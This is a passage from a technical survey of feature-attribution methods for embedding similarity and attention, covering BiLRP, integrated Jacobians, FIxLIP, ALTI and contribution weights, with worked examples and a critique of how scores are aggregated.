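The vector $x_i W_i$ is the contribution vector of feature $i$. Call it $c_i$, and call the corresponding vector for feature $j$ of the second input $d_j$. The score of the pair is $R_{ij} = c_i\cdot d_j$. This formula also works for a nonlinear encoder if the contribution vectors come from a complete attribution method. With baselines $x'$ and $z'$, the scores add up to

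$$\sum_{i,j} R_{ij} = \big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\cdot\big(f(z)-f(z')\big)$$

The total equals the similarity if the encoder maps both baselines to the zero vector.

Suppose an encoder has two dimensions, the first recording drinks and the second praise, and it compares "bad coffee" with "coffee not good". In the first text, "bad" contributes $(0,-1)$ and "coffee" $(2,0)$. In the second, "coffee" contributes $(2,0)$, "not" $(0,-3)$ and "good" $(0,2)$.

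| | coffee | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| coffee | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The similarity is 5. A first-order map of "bad coffee" contains only the last column, where "bad" scores 1. The score is small because a strong match with "not" and a clash with "good" largely cancel. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes how, in general, applying an attribution method twice splits each feature's score among its partners, and summing over the partners recovers the first-order score.

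### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, used LRP to compute the contribution vectors. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP from each of the $h$ embedding dimensions back to each input, then combines the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}_i(f_m, x)\;\mathrm{LRP}_j(f_m, z)$$

For each dimension $m$, the products form a table called an outer product, and BiLRP adds up the $h$ tables. The derivation starts from a rule that passes relevance between pairs of neurons, which would need a table at every layer with as many entries as the square of the number of neurons. Eberle and colleagues proved that this table always factorises into the results of separate LRP runs for the two inputs.

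Their LRP rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0,w)$ when it divides relevance, so a larger $\gamma$ sends more relevance through positive weights. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP reduces to multiplying the second derivative of the similarity by both features:

$$R_{ij} = x_i z_j\,\frac{\partial^2 \big(f(x)\cdot f(z)\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial z_j}$$

This simpler method is the two-input version of gradient times input, and it is just as sensitive to noisy gradients in deep networks.

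The scores provably sum to the similarity for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and an all-black input has a representation of zero. The proof does not cover the many pretrained networks that have biases, including VGG-16, the image classifier that Eberle and colleagues studied.

BiLRP needs $2h$ backward passes to explain a representation with $h$ values. For a 128 × 128 pixel image, the VGG-16 layer being explained has 8,192 values, which would take 16,384 passes. The representation was therefore projected onto 100 random dimensions, which reduces the number of passes to 200. Random projection preserves dot products only approximately, so the scores explain an approximation of the original similarity.

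One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. A correct explanation should link only the matching digits. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP found the matches but also produced spurious negative scores, most of which disappeared with $\gamma = 0.09$. The best $\gamma$ could be chosen by comparing each explanation with the correct one, but an analyst explaining a real model doesn't have a correct explanation to compare against.

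Eberle and colleagues also compared scanned astronomical tables from early printed books. In a network designed for this task, BiLRP linked identical digits even when they appeared in different positions, whereas VGG-16's similarity came partly from the tables' borders. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extends BiLRP to text using propagation rules designed for transformers.

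### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, generalised integrated gradients to two inputs. A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both. Write $s(x,z) = f(x)\cdot f(z)$ for the similarity. Integrated gradients starts from the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. With two inputs, the starting point is a difference of differences, which equals a double integral:

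$$s(x,z) - s(x',z) - s(x,z') + s(x',z') = \sum_{i,j}\int_{z'}^{z}\!\!\int_{x'}^{x} \frac{\partial^2 s(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_j}\,du_i\,dv_j$$

Since $f(u)$ does not depend on $v$, and $f(v)$ does not depend on $u$, the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals for each embedding dimension $k$. Along straight lines from the baselines, each single integral contains an averaged Jacobian,

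$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and similarly $J^z$ for the other input. The score of a pair is

$$R_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\Big(\sum_k J^x_{ki}J^z_{kj}\Big)(z_j - z'_j)$$

Each factor $(x_i - x'_i)J^x_{ki}$ is the ordinary integrated-gradients score for dimension $k$, so $R_{ij}$ is again a dot product of two contribution vectors.

Two sentences of 10 tokens each, with 768 numbers per token, have about 59 million pairs of features. Summing the scores within each pair of tokens gives a 10 × 10 table with the same total.

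The calculation needs one backward pass per embedding dimension for each input, at every step of the path. With 768 dimensions and 50 steps, the two inputs need 76,800 passes in total, although many can run in parallel. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that memory also becomes a problem for long texts, because each Jacobian has a row for every embedding dimension and a column for every input number.

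### The baseline must embed to zero

The scores sum to $s(x,z)$ only if the three terms that contain a baseline vanish. A baseline whose embedding is zero would guarantee this, but such an input is hard to find. Möller and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline and subtracted its embedding from every embedding, which makes the baseline's own embedding zero.

This shift changes the model's similarities, since $(a-r)\cdot(b-r)$ is generally different from $a\cdot b$. The researchers also replaced the cosine with the dot product, because the cosine is undefined for the zero vector, and then fine-tuned the model. They measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For the best model, S-MPNet, the rank correlation with the ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, where 100 is perfect. For RoBERTa, which had no earlier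 training as a sentence encoder, it fell from 86.1 to 77.7.

The loss of 1.7 points understates the drop in correlation in one respect, because both correlations use the cosine of the embeddings, while the attributions add up to the dot product. The adjusted model's dot products had a correlation of only 82.6.

### What the choice of layer hides

The input in these formulas can also be the token vectors at an intermediate layer. Later layers take less computation to explain because less of the network lies between them and the output. In S-MPNet, with 50 steps at layer 9, the attributions summed to within about 0.005 of the similarity. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for similar accuracy, and the errors for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500.

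The choice of layer also affects the signs of the scores. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of the scores at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output layer were positive. In one pair, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and contributed negatively to the similarity at layers 7 and 11, but not at the output layer. This is probably because each output vector already combines information from the whole sentence, so the vectors of two similar sentences resemble one another whichever words are at those positions. An auditor who looked only at the output layer would conclude that almost nothing in the texts reduced their similarity.

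Moving to an earlier layer reduces this problem, but it remains at layers 7 and 9. The row labelled "poorly" still describes the vector at that position, which also contains information from other words.

A heatmap that shows only the strongest pairs can also mislead. When Möller and colleagues sorted the pairs by absolute score, the top 5% added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs, the strongest scores summed to more than the total similarity or to a negative number, and the many weaker scores made up the difference. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78% of all pairs were included.

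### Approximate scores for unmodified sentence encoders

Few auditors can retrain the model they are examining, so *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) drops the shift and keeps the cosine. Padding tokens have a similarity near 0 to most sentences but near 1 to other padding tokens, so the scores add up to roughly $s(x,z)+1$.

The extra 1 can be larger than the similarity. One example in the paper compares "the dog is running after the cat in the garden" with a sentence about a kitten that a dog chases in a yard. The similarity is 0.703, the baseline's similarities to the two sentences are 0.030 and 0.051, and the two baselines have a similarity of 0.987. The scores therefore sum to $0.703 - 0.030 - 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609$. More than half of that total comes from the baseline terms, and the method cannot show which pairs it was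 assigned to.

To see how much this matters, they compared the approximate scores with exact ones from a shifted model trained the same way. For sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.5, the two sets of ten strongest token pairs overlapped by 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8, where 1 means identical sets. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two models. Agreement was poor for dissimilar sentences, so the approximate scores don't reliably explain why a search missed a document. An analyst can check each case by computing the three baseline similarities, which takes only a few forward passes.

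The 2024 paper also made the shifted model more accurate by letting it use the cosine. Its correlation with human ratings was 87.5, compared with 87.8 for an unshifted model with the same training. Möller and colleagues argued that the cosine is safe because the numerical integral never evaluates the baseline. This avoids dividing by zero, but it does not guarantee that the scores sum to the cosine, since a normalised embedding has length 1 even very close to the baseline. Dividing the exact dot-product scores by the two embeddings' final lengths gives scores that always sum to the cosine.

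Even with the exact method, a negative score may not indicate a contradiction. The positive scores for a sentence pair sometimes summed to more than 1, the highest possible cosine, so other scores had to be negative to bring the total down. Möller and colleagues suggested that these negative scores may fall on neutral pairs of words.

They then examined 87 sentences containing "not", each paired with the same sentence without it. The total score of "not" should be negative, but it was negative in only about 16% of cases for the unmodified model and 9% for the exact one. Opposite adjectives, as in "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly", scored lower than synonyms but rarely below zero. Because the signs of the scores are in doubt, the result for "not" would be weak evidence on its own that the models ignore negation. But Opitz and colleagues cite other studies that reached the same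 conclusion without attribution, including one in which most search models ranked documents differing only by a negation no better than chance.

### Matching words with image regions

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extended integrated Jacobians to two different encoders, one for images and one for text. The derivation is the same, with a black image and a row of padding tokens as baselines. The method scores every pair of a caption token and an image patch. Selecting a word gives a heatmap over the image, and selecting a region gives scores for the words. The scores sum to the similarity only approximately, because the method leaves the model unchanged and assumes that all three baseline terms are close to zero.

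They tested the method on photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects named in the caption. On the COCO dataset, with OpenAI's original CLIP, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name lay inside its box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, which amounts to the same method with zero baselines and a single integration step, reached 54.6%. Directly multiplying the final embeddings of patches and tokens reached only 21.4%, which is further evidence that output vectors represent the parts of an input poorly.

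The scores also distinguished between objects in the same image. When an image contained two different objects, the score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between its name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. About half of the cases where the method failed to locate an object showed scenes such as bathrooms or baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Moeller and colleagues attribute these failures to CLIP, but a box test cannot show whether the model or the attribution method confused the objects.

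Deletion tests gave a similar result on the image side. The area under the similarity curve (lower is better) was 16.33 for Moeller and colleagues' method, 20.25 for the next best and 20.47 for random scores. To avoid unrealistic masked images, they also changed captions by replacing one object with another plausible one. In 100 hand-made pairs based on COCO, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the changed word and the original object's box. On a set of automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the score in 74.1%. The changed captions are realistic inputs, but they test only the text side.

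*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to CLIP models to predict where people look.

### FIxLIP: pairs from masking

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, used masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of image patches and caption tokens and records the cosine similarity $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ that remains visible. It then fits a simple model to these values:

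$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

Here $e_i$ is a token's or patch's own effect, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction between two of them. Unlike BiLRP and integrated Jacobians, FIxLIP also scores pairs within the same input, such as two words of a caption.

Each token or patch stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. At $p = 0.5$, every mask is equally likely and the fitted $e_{ij}$ are Banzhaf interactions. The Banzhaf value is related to the Shapley value, but it averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features instead of over all orders in which features can be added. To make masked images less unrealistic, the method can raise $p$, which concentrates the fit on mostly intact inputs. However, even at $p = 0.7$, about 30% of the patches are still missing.

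Independent masks also save computation. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 passes, but every image can then be compared with every caption, which gives a million similarity values. This made model evaluation over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. However, 196 patches and 30 tokens still form 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs Baniecki and colleagues fit only a subset of them.

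The recognition test combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and paired it with a caption naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and the picture it names and negative between a word and the other pictures.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
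| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Second-order attribution of Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

First-order methods had little chance of succeeding with four objects, because they give each patch a single score for the whole caption. Comparing the two second-order methods is more informative. The gradient-based method did better with several objects, perhaps because it focuses on pairs that span the two inputs.

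FIxLIP did better in insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 COCO pairs. Baniecki and colleagues think the gradient-based method ranked tokens poorly because it omits individual effects and interactions within an input. These tests favour FIxLIP, however, because it was built to predict the similarity of masked inputs. FIxLIP worked better with $p = 0.7$ while less than half of the input was missing, and with $p = 0.3$ after that.

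In one example, a photograph showed a doll between two parking meters, and the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch showing the word "dollar". CLIP had matched the photograph to the right caption partly because the two words share letters. A first-order map could highlight both the word and the patch without showing the connection between them.

### When a first-order map is enough

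First-order methods suffice when the second input is fixed and defines the question, so the claim by Opitz and colleagues that they do not suffice for similarity models is too strong. If a user searches for "a dog on a beach" and wants to know which parts of a photograph matched the whole query, the target is $f(z)\cdot f(\tilde x)$ with $z$ held constant. This is an ordinary projection onto a fixed vector, as when Lin and colleagues used captions as a corpus for COCOA.

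As with any fixed projection, one attribution run is enough. The first-order map also works on unmodified encoders, because it doesn't require a baseline that embeds to zero.

An analyst who wants to explain only one word of the query still doesn't need a full table. They can compute that word's contribution vector $d_j$ and use it as the projection direction for the photograph. Under a linear method, this gives exactly that word's column of pair scores. It takes one run per embedding dimension on the query but only one run on the photograph.

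The full table is worth computing when the goal is to explain the match between two inputs rather than either input alone. An auditor who asks why a model considers two X-rays similar needs to know whether it matched the lungs or the hospital markers, and may not know in advance which region to select.

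## Adding up contributions: signed sums, absolute values and norms

An analyst who has no particular direction to explain and no second input to compare can attribute every dimension of a representation, then reduce each feature's contribution vector to a score. Signed aggregation adds the contributions, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Magnitude aggregation avoids this by using absolute values or vector lengths. In the three-token example, the choice between them moves token B from last place to joint first. The rows marked "rotated" give the scores after rotating the representation space by 45 degrees, which doesn't change the model's behaviour if the next layer's weights are rotated to match.

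| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution vector | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Sum of coordinates | 5 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of coordinates, rotated | 5.66 | −5.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Sum of absolute values, rotated | 5.66 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 12.73 |
| Euclidean norm, rotated or not | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1 | 9.25 |
| Share along the output, rotated or not | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

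The sum of coordinates is a projection onto the all-ones vector, here $(1,1)$, so it depends on the choice of axes. Averaging the coordinates only rescales these scores. The sum of absolute values also depends on the axes, since the rotation raises C's score by 41% but A's by 13%. The Euclidean norm doesn't depend on the axes, and it equals the distance the representation would move if we subtracted the feature's contribution vector.

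Norms don't distinguish support from opposition. A and B have equal norms although they push the representation in opposite directions along dimension 1. Norms also don't add up to the length of the representation. Here they total 9.25, but the length is only 3. Dividing each norm by 9.25 gives percentages that sum to 100, but these are shares of all the movement, including the part that cancelled. The ratio $3/9.25 = 0.32$ shows how much cancelled, since it would be 1 if every contribution pointed the same way.

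The result also depends on whether vectors are added before or after taking norms. If A and B belong to one phrase, adding their vectors gives $(0,2)$, which has a norm of 2, whereas adding their norms gives 8.25. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, adds contributions from several sets of answers before taking a Euclidean norm for each token, so opposite contributions can cancel. It ranks tokens by these norms but checks completeness with the signed sum, because norms would fail that check even if every contribution were correct.

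The last row of the table projects each contribution vector onto the output and divides by the output's squared length, $c_i\cdot f(x)/\|f(x)\|^2$. These shares add up to 1 and don't change under rotation. But a feature with a share of zero can still affect the output. Suppose two features contribute $(4,0)$ and $(-4,3)$. The output is again $(0,3)$, and the shares are 0 and 1. Removing the first feature would move the output by 4, which is more than the output's length of 3.

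Scores can also cancel across inputs. A word that scores 0.4 in half of its occurrences and −0.4 in the other half has a mean score of zero. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which explains a model that detects dementia from language, therefore reports two averages for each word. The mean signed score shows whether the word tends to support the diagnosis, and the mean absolute score shows how strongly it affects the output in either direction.

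### Weighting attention by vector length

Attention offers a natural test of these choices because an attention head literally adds up vectors. For the token at position $i$, it computes

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that token's vector after a learned linear transformation. If we hold the attention weights fixed, $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s exact contribution vector, so the analysis needs neither gradients nor a baseline. It does leave out the influence that tokens have on the weights themselves.

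Researchers had often used the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone to measure importance. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed the norm $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ instead. They applied both measures to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put large attention weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages, but by the norm these markers contributed little. For [SEP], the weight and the length of the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely offset each other. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

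This result supports an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to [SEP] when it would otherwise add nothing useful. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), although their attention weights were no larger on average. BERT therefore seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. In a German–English translation model, matching words to their translations was more accurate with norms than with attention weights.

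### A few dimensions can determine the norm

A Euclidean norm squares every coordinate, so unusually large coordinates have great influence. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of the 768 dimensions in four language models contributed to the cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In GPT-2's final layer, three dimensions contributed 97% of the average cosine. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6%. The largest contribution from a single dimension in word2vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, was 3%.

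These dimensions also determined which tokens looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, cosine similarities computed from the remaining dimensions explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original ones.

The dominant dimension there had an average value of 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. By a rough calculation, with 767 other dimensions, the large one accounts for nearly 99% of the squared length but only about 28% of the sum of absolute values, if the others follow a bell curve. The sum of absolute values is therefore less sensitive to outliers, although it depends on the choice of axes.

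Large dimensions may have little to do with what the model predicts. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and used the KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

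Later research calls the most extreme values "massive activations". According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), they can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and hardly change with the input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) places them in fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they appear abruptly in a single layer. A sudden rise in norms between layers therefore need not mean that the model has added information about the text.

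Deleting every outlier based on the GPT-2 and XLNet results would be unsafe. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outliers in the last layer can help a model predict frequent tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reviews research that found that suppressing massive activations harms some models but not others.

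A less drastic remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean $\mu_j$ over a reference dataset and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised embeddings this way, cosine similarities agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also had high variance.

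For contribution vectors measured from a baseline, the means cancel:

$$\frac{f_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} - \frac{f_j(x')-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} = \frac{f_j(x)-f_j(x')}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardising therefore just divides each column of the attribution matrix by $\sigma_j$. If the standard deviations in the three-token example were 4 and 1, the contribution vectors would become $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Their norms would be 1.41, 1.41 and 1, so A's score would be 1.4 times C's instead of 4.1 times. A projection onto the output still depends on the means, because they affect the output's direction.

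Standardising gives a dimension that barely varies as much weight as one that varies widely, which can magnify noise. The result also depends on the choice of axes. The length $\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the space, including a change of axes. However, it also magnifies directions with little variation.

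### ALTI: distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons not to use Euclidean norms for attention. The first is that the vectors have outlier dimensions. The second is that a long transformed vector may point away from the layer's output, because output vectors tend to point in similar directions while the transformed vectors that make them up are more spread out, especially in early layers.

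Their method, ALTI, covers a whole attention block, including the normalisation and the residual connection that adds a token's previous vector back in. Apart from constant terms, the output $y_i$ is again a sum of transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$. ALTI measures how close each of them is to the sum:

$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

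The subscript 1 denotes the sum of absolute values, so $d_{ij}$ is a Manhattan distance.

In the three-token example, the output is $(0,3)$, with an absolute sum of 3. A and B are each at distance 6 from it, so both score 0. C is at distance 2, so it scores 1 and gets all of the credit. The signed shares were one third each, since every token supplied 1 of the 3 units along the output. A and B get no credit under ALTI because they have large sideways components, even though these cancel in the total.

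Distance also penalizes vectors that overshoot the output. The vector $(0,6)$ points in the same direction as the output but is 3 too long, so it scores 0, the same as a zero vector. For the earlier pair $(4,0)$ and $(-4,3)$, both distances exceed the output's absolute sum, so the formula divides zero by zero. Such a division is unlikely in practice when the residual connection supplies a vector close to the output, but it shows that ALTI scores are not shares of a total.

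ALTI traces a final representation back to the input by multiplying the matrices of scores from successive layers. Ferrando and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using norms. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked tokens from short film reviews. A larger fall is better.

| Model | Euclidean norm | Euclidean distance from output | Manhattan distance from output |
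|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| RoBERTa | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| DistilBERT | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.332 |

On this task, most of the improvement came from replacing the norm with a distance from the output, which takes direction into account. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance, which should reduce the effect of outliers, helped less.

ALTI scores are never negative, so they can't identify a token that opposes the output. They also leave out the classifier applied to the final representation, so "positive review" and "negative review" get the same explanation. Getting a separate explanation for each class would require passing the contribution vectors through the classifier.

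### Contribution weights: signed shares of attention

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, kept the sign by projecting each vector onto the output. With $\tilde v_j$ for the transformed vector of token $j$ in one head, and $o_i$ for the combined output of all heads in the layer, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i\cdot(\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

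The weights sum to 1 over all tokens and heads. Each weight is the projection that Crabbé and van der Schaar used for self-similarity, applied to one attention layer and divided by the squared length.

The formula separates three factors: how strongly the head attends to the token, how long the token's vector is relative to the output, and how closely the two vectors align. If we treat the example's contribution vectors as already multiplied by their attention weights, A has a relative length of 1.37 and a cosine of 0.24, and C has a relative length of 0.33 and a cosine of 1, so the product is one third for both.

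Contribution weights can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel, because the formula divides by the squared output length. For example, contributions of $(5,0)$ and $(-4,0)$ sum to an output of $(1,0)$ and receive weights of 5 and −4. An average over many positions may then depend mainly on the positions where the output vector was short.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explained in Llama 3.1 8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45%, attention times relative length 58%, and attention times cosine 83%. Contribution weights are products of these factors, so some association was inevitable, but the comparison shows that variation in cosine mattered more than variation in length. For the first token, attention explained only 8%, while relative length times cosine explained 73%.

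### What the removal tests support

They then tested the measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head, they scored a token by its average contribution to all later positions. They set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing important tokens should raise perplexity more than removing unimportant ones.

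On mathematical word problems, contribution weights did better than attention weights and two norm-based measures at every removal rate in all four models. The ranking was similar on web text, except early on in DeepSeek-7B. On several question-answering and language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove. The tests did not include ALTI, so they don't show whether it works better than contribution weights.

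The researchers ranked tokens by the absolute value of their contribution weights. The strongest competing method multiplied attention by relative length, so it left out only the absolute value of the cosine. The results support taking alignment into account, but they don't show whether the sign matters, because a token with a weight of −0.3 ranked the same as one with a weight of 0.3. One could test the sign by removing the most positive and the most negative tokens separately and checking whether the output along the original direction falls in the first case and rises in the second.

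In the main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also left attention sinks in place. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its content. They identified sinks as tokens whose cosine similarity with the text's opening marker was above 0.95, and argued that removing sinks would obscure which tokens carry meaning.

When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the largest contribution weights caused a smoother decline. They concluded that ranking by attention wrongly treated structural tokens as important. But under the test's own rule, a measure should score better when removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, even removing low-ranked tokens did damage early on, because most measures ranked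 some sinks as unimportant.

An auditor who wants to know which words led to an answer can reasonably leave sinks out of the ranking, because they carry little of the text's content, but one deciding which parts of the computation can be removed safely must include them.

### Why attention sinks matter despite small contributions

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received an average attention weight of 0.708 but made an average contribution of 0.142. The published table gives the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.632 and 0.243. The contributions are signed averages, so larger positive and negative values may have cancelled.

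Many earlier accounts treated attention sinks as passive. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head can place unneeded attention on a token with a short vector and add almost nothing to its output, as Kobayashi and colleagues' results for [SEP] suggested. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also suppress information. The sink's vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors of other tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other.

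They hypothesize that many small attention weights add up to an unwanted drift in the direction that ordinary tokens share. The part of the sink vector opposite to this direction cancels the drift, and the perpendicular part keeps the output away from the shared direction. Perplexity rose steadily when they gradually shrank the sink's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector matters even though it is short.

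They also modelled the length of a head's output. If the sink receives attention $\alpha$ and has the vector $\tilde v_1$, then

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined vector, rescaled as if it received all the attention, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that rescaled vector with the sink's vector. If $\kappa = 1$, the sink's vector has length 0.5 and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, then $\gamma = -0.1$. The output is then shortest when the sink receives 76% of the attention, with a length of 0.41, compared with 0.5 when the sink receives all of it.

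The model produces a minimum at less than full attention even without opposition between vectors. With $\gamma = 0$ in the same example, the output is shortest at 80% attention, with a length of 0.45. Cunningham and Muça Cirone present this minimum as a sign that opposition matters, but opposition only makes it deeper.

The evidence for drift is also weaker than it looks. After removing the sink's vector, the researchers found that short head outputs all fell inside the cone that contains 90% of the other tokens' vectors. This largely follows from geometry, because any positively weighted sum of vectors inside a cone also lies inside it. Setting the whole sink vector to zero removes both its opposing part and its perpendicular part, so it doesn't show which one the model depends on. Removing each part separately would test the suppression account more directly.

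### Combining the dimensions of an input token

The same choice arises on the input side, where the analyst has to combine the scores for a token's embedding coordinates even when the target is a single logit. Let $e$ be a token's embedding and $g$ the gradient with respect to it. Gradient times input gives the products $g_k e_k$, whose sum is the dot product $g\cdot e$. Rotating the embedding space leaves this sum unchanged, because $g$ and $e$ rotate together, but it can change the norm of the products. If $g=(1,1)$ and $e=(2,-2)$, the products are 2 and −2, which have a sum of 0 and a norm of 2.83. After a 45-degree rotation, $g$ and $e$ lie along different axes, so both products and their norm are 0. For the plain gradient, rotation can change the mean of the coordinates but not the norm $\|g\|$.

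Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared such scores on text classifiers with known shortcuts. They inserted special tokens into the training data, and these tokens determined the correct label, either alone or in pairs. Models trained on this data labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data performed at chance on the same texts. A good attribution method should therefore rank the inserted tokens first. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were inserted, averaged over three datasets and three types of shortcut.

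| Score per token | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The gradient norm was clearly best for BERT, and signed gradient times input was clearly best for LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text in sequence. The mean gradient did poorly on both, as expected, since it is a projection onto an arbitrary direction. The test measures only whether a method finds the tokens, not whether it shows which label they support, so norms don't score worse for lacking a sign.

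Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied the reduction while keeping the attribution method the same. They gave multilingual models a sentence pair in English and in translation, then checked whether matching words received similar ranks. For gradient times input, the average rank correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the Euclidean norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the norm.

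This is strong evidence that norms are more consistent across translations, but consistency is a weak test of whether scores reflect the prediction. The norm of a layer's activations reached 0.70, almost the highest result, although activations don't depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. A score could do well just by giving names and rare words high values in both languages. When Zaman and Belinkov removed top-ranked tokens instead, the mean and the norm led to similar falls in probability, such as 0.295 and 0.315 for gradient times input. They attributed the small differences to noise from unnatural inputs, so neither test shows which one to use.

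### Root mean square over outputs in parameter decomposition

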